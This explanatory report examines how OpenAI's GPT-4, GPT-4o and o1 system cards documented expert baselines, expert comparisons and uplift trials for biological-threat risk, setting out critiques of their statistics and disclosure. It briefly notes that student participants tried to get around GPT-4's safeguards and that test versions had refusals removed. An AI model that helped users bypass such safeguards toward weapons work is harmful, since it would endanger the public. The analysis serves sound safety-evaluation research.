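# How frontier AI system cards documented human baselines and uplift trials, 2024 to 2026

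## What a system card claims when it compares a model with people

A system card is a document that an AI developer publishes with a new model to report which tests it ran, how the model performed and what the developer concluded about the model's safety. OpenAI and Anthropic use that name, while Google DeepMind calls its equivalents model cards and Frontier Safety Framework reports. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for what such documents should contain, calls them all "model reports".

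Part of a system card usually addresses whether the model could help someone cause severe harm, such as by making a biological or chemical weapon or carrying out a serious cyberattack. Developers use stand-ins, such as written tests and practice tasks, because they cannot let people attempt the real thing. To make sense of the results, they often compare the model with people.

### Capability thresholds

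OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework, a policy for handling dangerous abilities in their models. Each framework defines capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards.

A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help towards creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021 (wording reproduced in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*). Novices here are people with a basic relevant technical background. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy similarly asked whether a model could significantly help people "with basic technical backgrounds (e.g., undergraduate STEM degrees)" to obtain and deploy such weapons. Anthropic has since issued a third version (Anthropic, 2026). *Responsible Scaling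 Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, has a chapter on Risk Reports, a separate type of document with its own rules on redaction and outside review.

These thresholds compare what the same beginner could do with and without the model.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. If a developer wrongly decides that its model can't help a novice, it releases the model without first reducing those risks. Wrongly deciding that a model can help a novice also harms the company and everyone who would have benefited from the model, as Righetti's *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* (2024) points out. Safety evaluations now have some legal significance too. New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 require developers to report them publicly,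 as *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) notes, and OpenAI (2026) has published a document that ties its framework to Californian and European rules.

A developer can also make a precautionary classification, which treats the model as having reached a threshold without claiming to have shown that it has. The phrase "cannot rule out" signals such a classification. OpenAI used the phrase in August 2026 about critical cyber capabilities.

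### Why a raw score is not enough

Suppose a model correctly answers 64% of the questions on a virology benchmark (a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule). Is that a high score?

A model's score alone does not show how it compares with people. The questions may be easy or very hard, and the highest achievable score is uncertain because answer keys contain mistakes, even in well-known benchmarks. *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* (Righetti, 2024) reports that only 74% of the questions in GPQA, a graduate-level science test, had uncontroversially correct answers, and only 43% of the virology questions in MMLU, a broad knowledge test, were free of errors. On a test with similar flaws, a score in the sixties might already be as good as an expert's.

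A model can know a lot about biology without being much help to someone doing laboratory work. Righetti makes this point in *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* by considering progressively harder tests. The UK AI Safety Institute found that leading models did as well on hard biology questions as doctoral students who had an hour per question and free use of the internet. But this was a test of knowledge, and laboratory work also takes detailed plans and repeated adjustment to local conditions. A harder test could ask the model to diagnose what went wrong in an experiment. Even a model that passed might be little use to a layperson who doesn't know what to ask or lacks the hands-on skill to act on the answer.

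### Four kinds of human evidence

Developers bring people into their tests in four main ways. It's easy to run them together, because experts turn up in several of them.

An expert baseline is the score that people with professional knowledge of a field get on the same test as the model, which gives readers a human score to compare with the model's. "Human baseline" is the general term and covers novices as well. The people tested don't use the model, so a baseline can't directly show how much the model helps anyone. Developers summarise the same experts' results in different ways. A median baseline is the score of the middle expert, while a consensus baseline is the score of the group's pooled answers.

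In an expert comparison, judges see a model's answer and an expert's answer to the same question and choose the better one. This method suits questions with no single correct answer. The result is only a preference rate, so a model can win most comparisons even when both the model's and the experts' answers are too poor to act on.

Expert probing is a looser method in which specialists use the model and report how helpful they found it. They may notice dangers that the test writers didn't think of. But there is no control group, so no one knows how far the same specialists would have got with a search engine instead.

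In an uplift trial, researchers assign some participants to work with the model and others to a control group without it, usually with only internet access, and compare how the two groups do. Developers often report the result as an uplift ratio, which is the average score of the group with the model divided by the average score of the control group. A ratio of 2 can mean that scores rose from 40% to 80%, or from 3% to 6%, so the ratio is hard to interpret without the underlying scores.

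Of the four, only the uplift trial measures the quantity in the thresholds. It is also slow and expensive, and a developer can't simply rerun it on the next model. Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 studies with the people who ran them. The median sample was 110 participants, and some studies had fewer than 20.

NAAIMES (2026), in a best-practice document on the website of Singapore's AI safety institute, also lists expert capability assessment and human uplift studies as separate kinds of evaluation. AI companies use the word "uplift" less consistently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), Anthropic used it without a methodological definition, while OpenAI used it rarely, and then for changes between model versions. Readers therefore can't assume that a card reporting "uplift" describes a study with a control group.

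### Ruling a danger out

Since good uplift trials are rare, developers have often argued from easier tests. A rule-out test is one that is easier than the real harmful task, so that clear failure shows the model lacks the dangerous ability. Righetti, then an employee of the funder Open Philanthropy, spelled out the logic while checking OpenAI's card for o1-preview, which cited three multiple-choice tests as proxies for help in the laboratory. The argument has two premises:

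1. The test is clearly easier than the real task, here helping a novice.
2. The model clearly fails the test.

If both hold, the conclusion follows, because any model able to do the hard task would have passed the easy test, and this one didn't. But a model that passes may be dangerous, or it may just be good at easy tests. Righetti worried that companies would keep replacing each test with a slightly harder one without ever reaching a result that everybody accepted as proof of danger. To avoid this, he proposed working backwards from a very demanding trial, in which non-experts with either an AI mentor or only the internet would have three months and $50,000 each to produce a relatively harmless virus from start to finish.

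The first premise is a judgement about the test, and a reader with some knowledge of the field can assess it from a description and a sample question. The second, that the model "clearly fails", depends on a pass mark. A model that scores no better than random guessing has failed by anyone's standard. Above that level, the natural pass mark is a human score. If working scientists who could coach a beginner through the task score about 80%, a model with the same ability should score near that, and a model at 35% probably lacks it.

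Even with an expert score, people can disagree about how far below it a model must score to count as failing. A model at 70% is worse than experts at 80%, but if novices score 30%, they may still learn a good deal from it. McCaslin and colleagues use a stricter threshold in their worked example, the novice average of 60% on a multiple-choice laboratory test. They treat a score below 60% as strong evidence that the model lacks the dangerous ability, and anything higher as a reason for more testing.

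### One score, two conclusions

An invented case shows how much can hang on the human side. A developer reports that its model scored 64% on 100 troubleshooting questions, and concludes that the model lacks expert-level skill. The card doesn't describe any human baseline. Either of these two studies could lie behind it:

| | Study A | Study B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 20 doctoral students from various branches of biology | 6 senior virologists, each answering only questions in their own specialty |
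| Conditions | 2 minutes per question, no internet, flat fee | A full day, internet access, bonus for high scores |
| Average human score | 45% | 82% |
| Model's score | 64% | 64% |
| Second premise | False: the model beats the experts by 19 points | Plausible: the model falls 18 points short |

A developer could truthfully call either study an expert baseline. It would have to drop the rule-out claim if it used Study A, but might be able to keep it if it used Study B.

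The choice of summary can have the same effect with a single group of people. If five experts each get 60% of the questions right and make their mistakes independently, at least three of them will be right on about 68% of the questions. A model that scores 64% would then beat the median expert but lose to the panel's majority vote.

In a rule-out argument, using stronger experts makes the test less cautious, because a higher human score makes it easier to say that the model fell short. A careless baseline errs the other way. McCaslin and colleagues note that people who lack time, tools or motivation produce an artificially low score, which can make the model look more dangerous than it is.

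### What a reader needs in order to check

STREAM is the most detailed attempt so far to write down what a card should disclose about these tests. Version 1 appeared in August 2025 and has 28 criteria for chemical and biological benchmarks. Its authors consulted 23 experts, some of them at AI companies. It isn't independent of the criticism above, since Righetti is a co-author and the standard draws heavily on his earlier checklist. But its three items on human baselines are specific enough to serve as a yardstick:

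| Baseline item | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Sample and recruitment | Number of people, their field, their education or experience | How the developer found them, and anything likely to bias the sample |
| Scores and differences from the AI test | A summary score | A measure of uncertainty, the reason for choosing that summary, and any way in which the people's test differed from the model's |
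| How performance was elicited | Time allowed, and resources such as internet access | Incentives, time that people actually spent, and any problems during the test |

The uncertainty measure matters when groups are small. Suppose experts average 76%, with a standard deviation of 15 points between individuals. With five experts, the 95% confidence interval for that average runs from about 57% to 95%, which includes a model's score of 64%. With fifty experts, the interval shrinks to roughly 72% to 80%, and the model's score falls below it.

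STREAM covers two other disclosures that bear on the comparison, grading and the results that would have changed the developer's conclusion, under separate headings. For open-ended answers, a reader needs to know who the graders were, whether they knew which answers came from the model, and how often they agreed. STREAM also calls for developers to report the scores that would rule a capability in or out, whether they fixed those scores before running the test, and what evidence would have overturned their overall conclusion. Otherwise a developer can decide what counts as failing after seeing the model's score.

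All of this has to appear in the card itself. If the benchmark's creators published an expert score and the developer left it out, the card doesn't meet the standard. A developer may skip the baseline if it explains why and offers another reference point, such as thresholds from an expert panel. It may also withhold sensitive details if it shares them with an independent body whose statement appears in the card. The standard covers only reporting, so an honest account of a bad test can get full marks. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) later applied it to real cards.

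STREAM v1 does not cover uplift trials, although they are the evidence that bears most directly on the thresholds. An appendix offers preliminary guidance. It recommends that developers disclose how they chose the task, what they meant by "novice", how large an effect the study could have detected, and how they kept the control group away from AI tools. They should also say what training participants had in using AI, which models the treatment group used, and whether the safeguards were switched on. One practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed in mid-2025 complained that model cards often made it very difficult to know what the researchers had done: "Did they have a day to do the task? A week?"

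## OpenAI's January 2024 trial and the GPT-4o system card

In January 2024 OpenAI published an uplift trial of GPT-4, its most powerful model at the time. The research report, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), has six appendices. Six months later OpenAI reported a similar trial of the newer GPT-4o in one paragraph and a chart in that model's system card. The second trial was better designed in one important respect, but OpenAI disclosed too little about it for readers to check the results.

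### The GPT-4 trial

OpenAI wanted a "tripwire", a test that would show when a model made dangerous biological information easier to get than it already is on the internet. It recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Within each cohort, it randomly assigned 25 people to a control group with internet access and 25 to a treatment group with internet access and GPT-4.

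Biosecurity specialists at the firm Gryphon Scientific wrote five research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. The 100 participants were assigned all five in random order, in a supervised session of up to five hours. Two did not finish, and the median time was a little over three hours in both cohorts. OpenAI told the control group that any use of generative AI would lead to disqualification, and a proctor watched the experts' screens.

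A virologist from Gryphon scored the answers against a detailed rubric, a second expert confirmed the scores, and OpenAI used a model as a third check. The human graders did not know which answers came from people with GPT-4. They used 10-point scales for accuracy (whether the answer had all the key steps), completeness (whether it had the details needed to carry them out) and innovation. OpenAI also recorded how long each task took and how hard participants found it.

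With GPT-4, mean accuracy was 0.88 points higher among experts and 0.25 points higher among students. Mean completeness was 0.82 and 0.41 points higher, respectively. None of these differences was statistically significant. Access to GPT-4 made no clear difference to innovation, speed or perceived difficulty.

OpenAI particularly doubted the completeness result because language models write long answers, while people searching the web don't always note down every detail they find. Some of the gain may therefore only reflect how much people wrote. OpenAI also counted the participants who scored at least 8 out of 10 for accuracy, a level it chose as a sign of concern. More people reached that level with GPT-4 on almost every task, but again the difference was not significant. Overall, OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift".

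### Limits of the design

The two cohorts used different versions of GPT-4. Experts had a research-only version that answered dangerous questions directly. Students had the standard version, and OpenAI noticed them spending a fair amount of time trying to get around its safeguards. By one automated count, about 10% of the students' conversations contained a refusal or a technical error, against about 1% of the experts'. The experts' larger gain may therefore come from their training, their less restricted model, or both. In this study, OpenAI did not test the students with an unrestricted model, though they were the group closest to the novices in its later "High" threshold.

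The students were more educated and experienced than OpenAI had expected, with a median age of 25, and the company declined to draw strong conclusions about students in general.

Sample size was another problem. OpenAI limited the study to 100 people partly because of cost and partly because every repetition exposes more people to hazardous information. It acknowledged that a sample this size could detect only very large effects. With 25 people per group, as in OpenAI's study, a one-sided test at the usual 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. Having the same chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation would take about 50 people per group.

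Several other features of the trial could have made the measured uplift too small. GPT-4 had no browsing or data-analysis tools. Participants worked alone, though real attackers might work in groups. People in the treatment group did not have to use the model, and some never did, which would dilute any effect.

OpenAI also acknowledged that the study didn't test laboratory work, which could be a serious obstacle, especially for students. Many practitioners whom McCaslin and colleagues interviewed for STREAM were harsher, finding exercises in planning a threat on paper "highly dubious" as a proxy for realistic threats.

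The scoring rule also added some noise. Participants who missed a preliminary step got no points for later, more advanced steps in the same category. OpenAI reasoned that failure at a basic step would prevent success later. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, pointed out that someone who slipped early and got everything else right could score about the same as someone who knew nothing. Walsh also wrote that the experiment used just one threat scenario, but in OpenAI's account each task concerned a different biological agent and process. Each stage still had only one task, so Walsh's doubt about how far the results generalise remains valid.

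### Does Marcus's criticism hold?

Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, argued that OpenAI's numbers were more worrying than its conclusion suggested. He mainly criticized the statistics.

Running 20 tests on pure noise at the 5% significance level produces about one false positive on average. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the 5% by the number of tests. In an appendix, OpenAI describes comparing the groups on every metric, for each task and each cohort. Five metrics, five tasks and two cohorts would make 50 comparisons, each with a threshold of 0.1%. OpenAI doesn't give the number of comparisons it used, so 50 is a reconstruction. At that threshold, with 25 people per group, the true difference would have to be about 1.1 standard deviations for an 80% chance of detecting it.

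Marcus objected that this correction suits studies that try many comparisons with no clear hypothesis. OpenAI had an obvious hypothesis, that access to the model makes people more accurate, and could have addressed it with a single test of overall accuracy, which would have needed no correction.

In footnote C, OpenAI concedes that if it had assessed only total accuracy, and so had not adjusted for multiple comparisons, "this difference would be statistically significant." OpenAI itself warned in the same write-up that standard methods aim to minimise false positives, while a false negative could be far more harmful in tests of dangerous capabilities. A Bonferroni correction reduces false positives but increases false negatives, so it is the wrong choice for a test meant to give early warning of danger.

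OpenAI had some reason to be cautious, because it measured five outcomes in two cohorts and the write-up doesn't identify a main outcome fixed in advance. An analyst who settles on total accuracy after seeing the data has had several chances to find a significant difference. The footnote also gives no p-value, so readers can't tell whether the result would have survived a milder correction, such as one for ten cohort-level totals instead of 50 separate comparisons. Nor does it specify whether "this difference" refers to the experts, the students or everyone together. Walsh's summary of the dispute says that "the results" would have been significant without the correction, but OpenAI conceded this only for total accuracy.

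Marcus's central criticism holds, but it supports only the modest conclusion that the trial found some evidence that GPT-4 improved accuracy and that OpenAI understated that evidence in its headline. Some of his supporting points are weaker.

- He wrote that OpenAI had reported neither its p-value nor the test it used. The write-up does name its tests: one-sided t-tests, repeated with the Mann-Whitney test, and Barnard's exact test for the share of people scoring 8 or more. He is right that its text gives no p-value for the headline accuracy gain.
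- He observed that more experts reached 8 out of 10 with GPT-4 on all five tasks, and compared this to five coin flips landing the same way, a 1 in 32 chance. But the same people did all five tasks. If the treatment group happened to contain a few stronger biologists, it would tend to come out ahead every time, so the true odds are less impressive.
- He noted that four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached 8 on the formulation task, against one of 25 without it. That is a fourfold difference, but random assignment alone would produce a split at least this favourable to GPT-4 about 17% of the time.
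- He thought that non-experts were less of a worry because few of them reached the threshold. The students' restricted model makes that inference unsafe.

Marcus also pointed out that failing to find a significant effect doesn't prove there is none, which bears directly on the words "at most". If the footnote refers to the experts' gain of 0.88 points, that gain must have had a standard error of no more than about 0.52 points to pass an uncorrected one-sided test. At that limit, the 95% confidence interval would run from slightly below zero to about 1.9 points. The observed average was mild, but the data may have been compatible with a gain twice that size. A developer that wants to rule out a large uplift needs to report the upper end of the confidence interval.

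OpenAI was more careful in its discussion section than in its headline. It interpreted the results as indicating that the research-only GPT-4 "may increase experts' ability to access information about biological threats", and said it didn't know how large an increase would matter. A forum summary, *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs*, nonetheless took the study to show that models had no strong effect on people's ability to create bioweapons, though its author later added a note about Marcus's objection. A table of trials in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) records the finding as at most mild and not significant after correction.

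### The GPT-4o trial

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, published on August 8, 2024, describes another trial with experts and novices in its biology section. The trial used questions written with Gryphon Scientific and covered the same five stages. OpenAI randomly assigned each participant to get help from the internet, GPT-4o, or a research-only version of GPT-4o trained to answer without refusing.

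The third arm removed the most serious confound in the January design. Novices as well as experts used both versions of the model, so OpenAI could separate the effect of expertise from the effect of refusals and see what novices achieved with the safeguards off.

| | GPT-4 study, January 2024 | GPT-4o card, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 50 biology PhDs with laboratory experience; 50 students with at least one university biology course | "Experts and novices", with no definition |
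| People per group | 25 | Not stated |
| Arms | Internet; internet plus GPT-4 | Internet; GPT-4o; research-only GPT-4o |
| Model without refusals | Experts only | A separate arm for both cohorts |
| Time allowed | Up to five hours, with median times | Not stated |
| Grading | Rubric, two experts, a model as third check; graders blind to group | Rubric; no account of the graders or blinding |
| Result | Average gains on 10-point scales, and the share scoring 8 or more | Pass rates in a plot; pass mark not stated |
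| Uncertainty | Significance tests and correction named; p-values for some results | None in the text |
| Stated limitations | Ten | None for this trial |

Despite the similarities, OpenAI doesn't confirm in the card's biology section that the GPT-4o trial kept January's recruitment, five-hour duration or pass mark of 8 out of 10, and it did change other parts of the design. In January the treatment group had GPT-4 in addition to the internet. The card's wording is ambiguous, but it suggests that people in the GPT-4o arms had only the model. If so, the trial tested GPT-4o as a substitute for a search engine, and it could understate what someone would achieve with both.

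The choice of pass mark affects how large a model's benefit appears. Suppose a hypothetical group averages 5 out of 10 with a standard deviation of 2, and a model raises everyone's score by 0.88 points, the experts' gain in the January trial. With a pass mark of 8, the pass rate roughly doubles, from about 7% to 14%. With a pass mark of 5, it rises from 50% to 67%. Because OpenAI switched from average scores to pass rates, readers also cannot check whether GPT-4o helped people more than GPT-4 had.

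The plot has 30 bars, one for each combination of five tasks, two cohorts and three arms, but the text gives no group sizes. A rise in the pass rate from 40% to 60% could easily be due to chance with 25 people in each arm, but would be strong evidence of a real difference with 100.

The choice of participants also matters. In a RAND Corporation study of attack planning, published the same month as OpenAI's GPT-4 trial, a team with unusual experience of language models scored almost twice as high on average as comparable teams. Walsh inferred that a team's make-up probably mattered more than its access to a chatbot. A system card that doesn't define its experts and novices therefore omits information that may matter more than whether participants had access to the model.

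The need to keep dangerous biology secret can't explain most of these gaps. OpenAI had good reason to withhold the tasks and the scoring rubric, as it did in January, but in January it also published group sizes, time limits and a score threshold, apparently seeing no danger in them. The GPT-4o card gives more detail about OpenAI's tests of political persuasion, including a sample of over 3,800 people for the voice study, effect sizes and references to thresholds that OpenAI registered in advance.

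### Whether "Low" follows from the plot

OpenAI's framework at the time graded each risk as low, medium, high or critical. The company's Safety Advisory Group recommended "low" for GPT-4o on biological threats. The card's one-sentence explanation is that the model does not advance biological threat creation enough to meet the medium threshold.

The plot shows that people with GPT-4o clearly did better than people with the internet, though OpenAI doesn't mention this in the text. The improvement may still be too small to matter, so the "low" rating may well be right. But OpenAI doesn't state what pass rate, or what gain over the internet group, would have counted as medium, so readers can't tell from the plot whether the rating is correct.

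Novices also scored similarly to experts, which is odd on a test of specialised biology. The novices may have been well-educated students, as in January, or the questions may have mostly tested the ability to find and write up information, so that a doctorate helped little. The second explanation would make the scores less alarming, but ruling out the risk would still require a clear failure, and people with the model did better than the control group.

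The card's other biological evidence is a test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, for which OpenAI gives no human baseline. GPT-4o scored 69%, with the consensus of ten attempts taken as its answer to each question.

A medium rating for biology would not have changed GPT-4o's overall rating or OpenAI's decision to release it. The model was already rated medium overall because of its persuasion results, and OpenAI allowed the release of models rated medium or below. The missing threshold became more important about a month later, when OpenAI rated its next model, o1-preview, as medium for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, as *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* notes. Readers could not tell how far apart the two models were. The gaps in the trial's documentation also carried over into later cards, because OpenAI reused the internet group's best expert answers as the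 human baseline in its o1 comparisons.

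## Expert comparisons in the o1-preview and o1 system cards, autumn 2024

OpenAI (2024) published a system card for o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini on September 12, 2024, five weeks after the GPT-4o card. Both models reason at length before they answer. OpenAI (2024) published a second card on December 5 for the full version, o1.

OpenAI rated all three models medium for biological threats because they could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat. It did not rate them high because, it wrote, the models do not enable non-experts to create biological threats, which "requires hands-on laboratory skills that the models cannot replace." OpenAI repeated this explanation word for word in December. A high rating would have blocked release until safeguards brought the risk down to medium.

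That sentence sets a different standard from OpenAI's own threshold. At the time, a model counted as high if it enabled anyone with basic training, such as an introductory university biology course, to create a threat. A model can't do laboratory work itself, but it might coach someone who can, much as a laboratory supervisor would. The threshold therefore depends on how well the models explain and troubleshoot laboratory work, and both cards include tests of that.

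### Model answers against expert answers

In the expert comparison, biologists with PhDs chose between a model's answer and an expert's answer to long questions about laboratory work for a biological threat. They judged how accurate each answer was, how easy it was to understand, and how easy it would be to carry out in a laboratory. For the September card, OpenAI collected 5,575 comparisons from 44 evaluators, covering five model versions. For the December card, OpenAI used 46 evaluators and seven versions, and gave the number of comparisons only as "thousands".

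The published win rates are for "pre-mitigation" models, research versions without the final safety training. A rate of 50% means evaluators preferred the model's answer half the time.

| Pre-mitigation model | Accuracy | Understanding | Ease of execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51.5% | 61.2% | 54.1% |
| o1-mini | 67.4% | 50.6% | 79.6% |
| o1-preview | 72.4% | 69.5% | 74.3% |
| o1 (December card) | 75% | 69% | 80% |

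The human answers came from the GPT-4o trial, in which some experts had worked with only the internet. For each comparison, OpenAI randomly picked one of that group's three top-scoring responses. Using the best answers makes the comparison more demanding, but how much more depends on the number of experts. The top three would be the best 12% of 25 answers, but the best half of six. OpenAI didn't report the size of the group or the time allowed in the GPT-4o card or in either o1 card.

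In his critique of the September card, Righetti inferred from various sources that such questions took people 25 to 40 minutes. A specialist with a full day could probably write a better answer, so a model that beats answers written in that time hasn't necessarily matched what experts can do.

OpenAI formatted the expert answers to control for differences in style, but it doesn't explain how or say whether evaluators knew which answer came from the model. Nobody carried out the procedures, so evaluators judged "ease of execution" only by reading the answers.

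The 5,575 comparisons are weaker evidence than the same number of independent ones would be. If an expert's answer leaves out a vital step, every evaluator who sees it is likely to prefer the model's answer, so a hundred such votes reflect one fact about one answer. An even split would give each model version about 1,100 comparisons. If those were independent, o1-preview's 72.4% for accuracy would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 70% to 75%, but because they aren't, the real uncertainty is larger.

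OpenAI does not state how many questions it used. If there were five, as in the GPT-4o trial, with three expert answers to each, the evaluators were comparing the models with only 15 human texts. If o1-preview's win rate also varied between those five questions with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the 95% interval for its average on questions of this kind would run from about 54% to 91%, and hiring more evaluators would hardly narrow it. The model would probably still be ahead of the experts, but the size of its lead would be uncertain.

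Evaluators liked GPT-4o's answers about as much as the experts' answers. Yet GPT-4o seems to have scored close to zero when OpenAI used a model to grade answers to its long-form questions, going by Righetti's reading of the chart. The most likely reason is that GPT-4o refused to answer. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), a later OpenAI paper, reports that the company's released models score about 0% on these questions because they always refuse. If GPT-4o was refusing here too, some of the "significant uplifts over GPT-4o" that OpenAI reported for the o1 models came from removing safeguards rather than from greater ability.

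The expert comparison supports the medium rating, since the models did so well. For the same reason, it can't support the claim about non-experts.

### Expert probing without a control group

OpenAI also gave six biology experts access to pre-mitigation o1-preview for a week while they answered long-form questions. All six found it significantly useful beyond what the internet offered and said it sped up their searches. Two said it gave them information they wouldn't have found online. They also noticed that it invented citations and had trouble with the details of very long protocols.

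For this exercise, OpenAI reports only what the experts thought. It gives no scores, and no group worked without the model, although OpenAI describes the exercise in its table of tests as measuring how well experts perform with the model's help "vs. without". In December OpenAI reported the same exercise with o1, again with six experts. All six again said the model sped up their searches, and two said it gave them information they wouldn't have found online.

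The December card adds two larger rounds of expert testing. Specialists from Signature Science, a company that works on national security, tried 34 scenarios for designing new chemical or biological threats. They rated 22 medium risk and 12 low, and found no significant uplift beyond existing resources. Nine experts held 42 conversations with the model about radiological and nuclear weapons. The final ratings were low risk for 32 conversations and medium for 10.

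Four of those 42 conversations were first rated high, and OpenAI lowered their ratings after more experts reviewed them. Only conversations that someone had rated high or above went to extra reviewers, so the procedure couldn't catch a rating that was too low.

Neither o1 card reports a new trial with a control group, so readers had to rely on tests of the models alone for evidence about novices.

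### Righetti's three tests

In October 2024, Righetti's *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* examined the three multiple-choice tests in the September card that come closest to measuring laboratory help. He applied the rule-out argument to each, asking whether the test was clearly easier than helping a novice and whether o1-preview clearly failed it. Two of the tests, ProtocolQA and Cloning Scenarios, are part of LAB-Bench, a benchmark from the research organisation FutureHouse. Righetti disclosed that his employer had funded them.

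| Test | Questions | o1-preview | Experts | Expert score in the September card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | 108 | 81% (final model) | About 79% | No |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Not stated | 69.1% (pre-mitigation) | Not published at the time | No |
| Cloning Scenarios | 33 | 39.4% (pre-mitigation) | 60% | No |

ProtocolQA is a set of questions about how to fix laboratory protocols that contain an error or omission. Righetti thought it was easier than real laboratory work, partly because the model only has to pick an answer from a list. A clear failure would therefore have been solid evidence that the model couldn't help a novice.

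But o1-preview did not fail. A near-final version scored 73.1% after safety training, and OpenAI reported that the final model scored 81%. FutureHouse had already published a score of about 79% for experts who could use Google. On 108 questions, a two-point difference is well within random variation, so the final model did about as well as the experts. OpenAI left out the expert score, which readers needed in order to see that the rule-out argument fails here.

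The tacit-knowledge test covers what people usually learn from colleagues or by trying a procedure themselves. OpenAI created it with Gryphon Scientific and did not publish sample questions. Righetti could say only that it seemed harder than ProtocolQA and that clear failure might be decent evidence. In its table of tests, OpenAI asks whether models can "answer as well as experts" on these questions, but it gives no expert score.

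OpenAI wrote that o1-preview "non-trivially" outperformed GPT-4o on this test. o1-preview scored 69.1% and GPT-4o scored 66.7%, a gap Righetti called pretty trivial. After safety training, o1-preview also scored 66.7%. The gap looks even smaller given that OpenAI's August card had reported 69% for GPT-4o, using a vote of 10 attempts per question instead of 32. Righetti also pointed out that an average can hide large differences between pathogens. A model could score 90% on one and 40% on another, and the higher score would matter most to someone working on that pathogen.

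Cloning Scenarios was the only test with a clear gap between o1-preview and experts. Its questions cover the outcomes of complicated experiments that cut and join pieces of DNA. Experts needed specialised software and 10 to 60 minutes per question, and still got only 60% right. Random guessing would score 20%. o1-preview answered 13 of 33 questions correctly, or 39.4%, with a 95% interval of about 25% to 56%, so the gap between its score and the experts' is probably real.

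Righetti was suspicious that four of the five model versions scored exactly 39.4%. He believed the test had 41 questions, but OpenAI reports 33. With 33 questions, scores can only differ in steps of about three percentage points, which makes the identical scores less surprising.

The bigger problem is that o1-preview fell clearly short only on this test, where failure is the weakest evidence that a model poses little risk. FutureHouse built it to see whether models could help professional biologists with new research. Some biological threats need no molecular cloning, and for others the cloning may be easier than these puzzles. The test also has little to do with troubleshooting at the bench, so a model could fail it and still coach a novice well.

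The way OpenAI ran the test may also have lowered its model's score, since an older version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored about 50%. Unlike the experts, OpenAI's model had no DNA software. When the US AI Safety Institute gave o1-preview and other models such tools in a pilot study, it found no clear effect on the cloning test. Two months later, NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* reported that tools raised o1's scores on biology research questions, especially those about DNA and protein sequences. The institute compared o1 only with other models, so its published summary doesn't show how o1 with tools compares with experts.

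The 60% expert score is also uncertain, because FutureHouse thought its experts could have done better if they had tried harder. *LABBench2* (2026), which introduces a successor to the benchmark, notes that models have since passed the human score on Cloning Scenarios and repeats the warning about how FutureHouse measured that score.

Righetti wrote that he couldn't tell whether o1-preview met the definition of high risk, and that he didn't know whether OpenAI could either. He also gave OpenAI credit for publishing enough to let him check.

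OpenAI called the LAB-Bench results only an "early indicator" while it developed full laboratory tests with Los Alamos National Laboratory, and it based its claim on the nature of laboratory work. It could therefore argue that the claim never depended on these scores. If so, the claim is an assumption about how much a novice can learn from a model, and OpenAI released o1-preview before it had the laboratory results to test that assumption.

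### What changed in December

Many of the tests in the o1 card were new or revised, and three of them came with expert scores.

| Test in the December card | Models | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | All below both baselines | Consensus 57%, median 42% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | All between the two baselines | Consensus 80%, median 57% |
| BioLP-Bench | o1-preview 36%, o1 33–34% | Average 38.4% |
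| Virology troubleshooting | o1 59% | None |
| Tacit knowledge, open-ended | o1 models at least 11 points above GPT-4o | None |

The most substantial addition was a new version of ProtocolQA. OpenAI turned the 108 multiple-choice questions into short-answer questions, which it described as harder and more realistic, and gave them to 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience. Every model scored below the scientists' median of 42%.

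This baseline is much better documented than anything in the September card, but OpenAI doesn't state the scientists' fields, how it recruited them, how long they had, whether they could use the internet, or whether each answered all 108 questions. It also gives no measure of uncertainty. With 19 people, a 95% confidence interval for the median runs roughly from the fifth-lowest score to the fifth-highest, but readers can't calculate it because OpenAI did not publish the individual scores.

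OpenAI reported two expert scores for the tacit-knowledge test but no information about the experts. Eight months later, the 2025 paper included their qualifications (a PhD in a field such as virology, genetics or microbiology, and at least a year in the laboratory) but not the number of experts.

OpenAI dropped Cloning Scenarios from the o1 system card and gave no reason in the biology section. It was the weakest of the three tests as evidence about novices, so there is a case for dropping it. But it was also the only test in September on which o1-preview clearly did worse than experts.

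### Consensus and median baselines

OpenAI used both "consensus" and "median" expert scores in December without defining either term. "Consensus" could mean several things, though "median" can only mean the middle expert's score.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* explains the consensus score for the tacit-knowledge test. OpenAI took the experts' most common answer to each question and graded those answers as a single test. The score was 80%, though no individual expert may have scored that high.

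A consensus on the open-ended ProtocolQA cannot be a count of the options experts chose, because short-answer questions have no options. The same paper gives 54% for this test, instead of 57%, and describes it as the accuracy of the 80th-percentile expert, which is one strong individual's score rather than a pooled answer.

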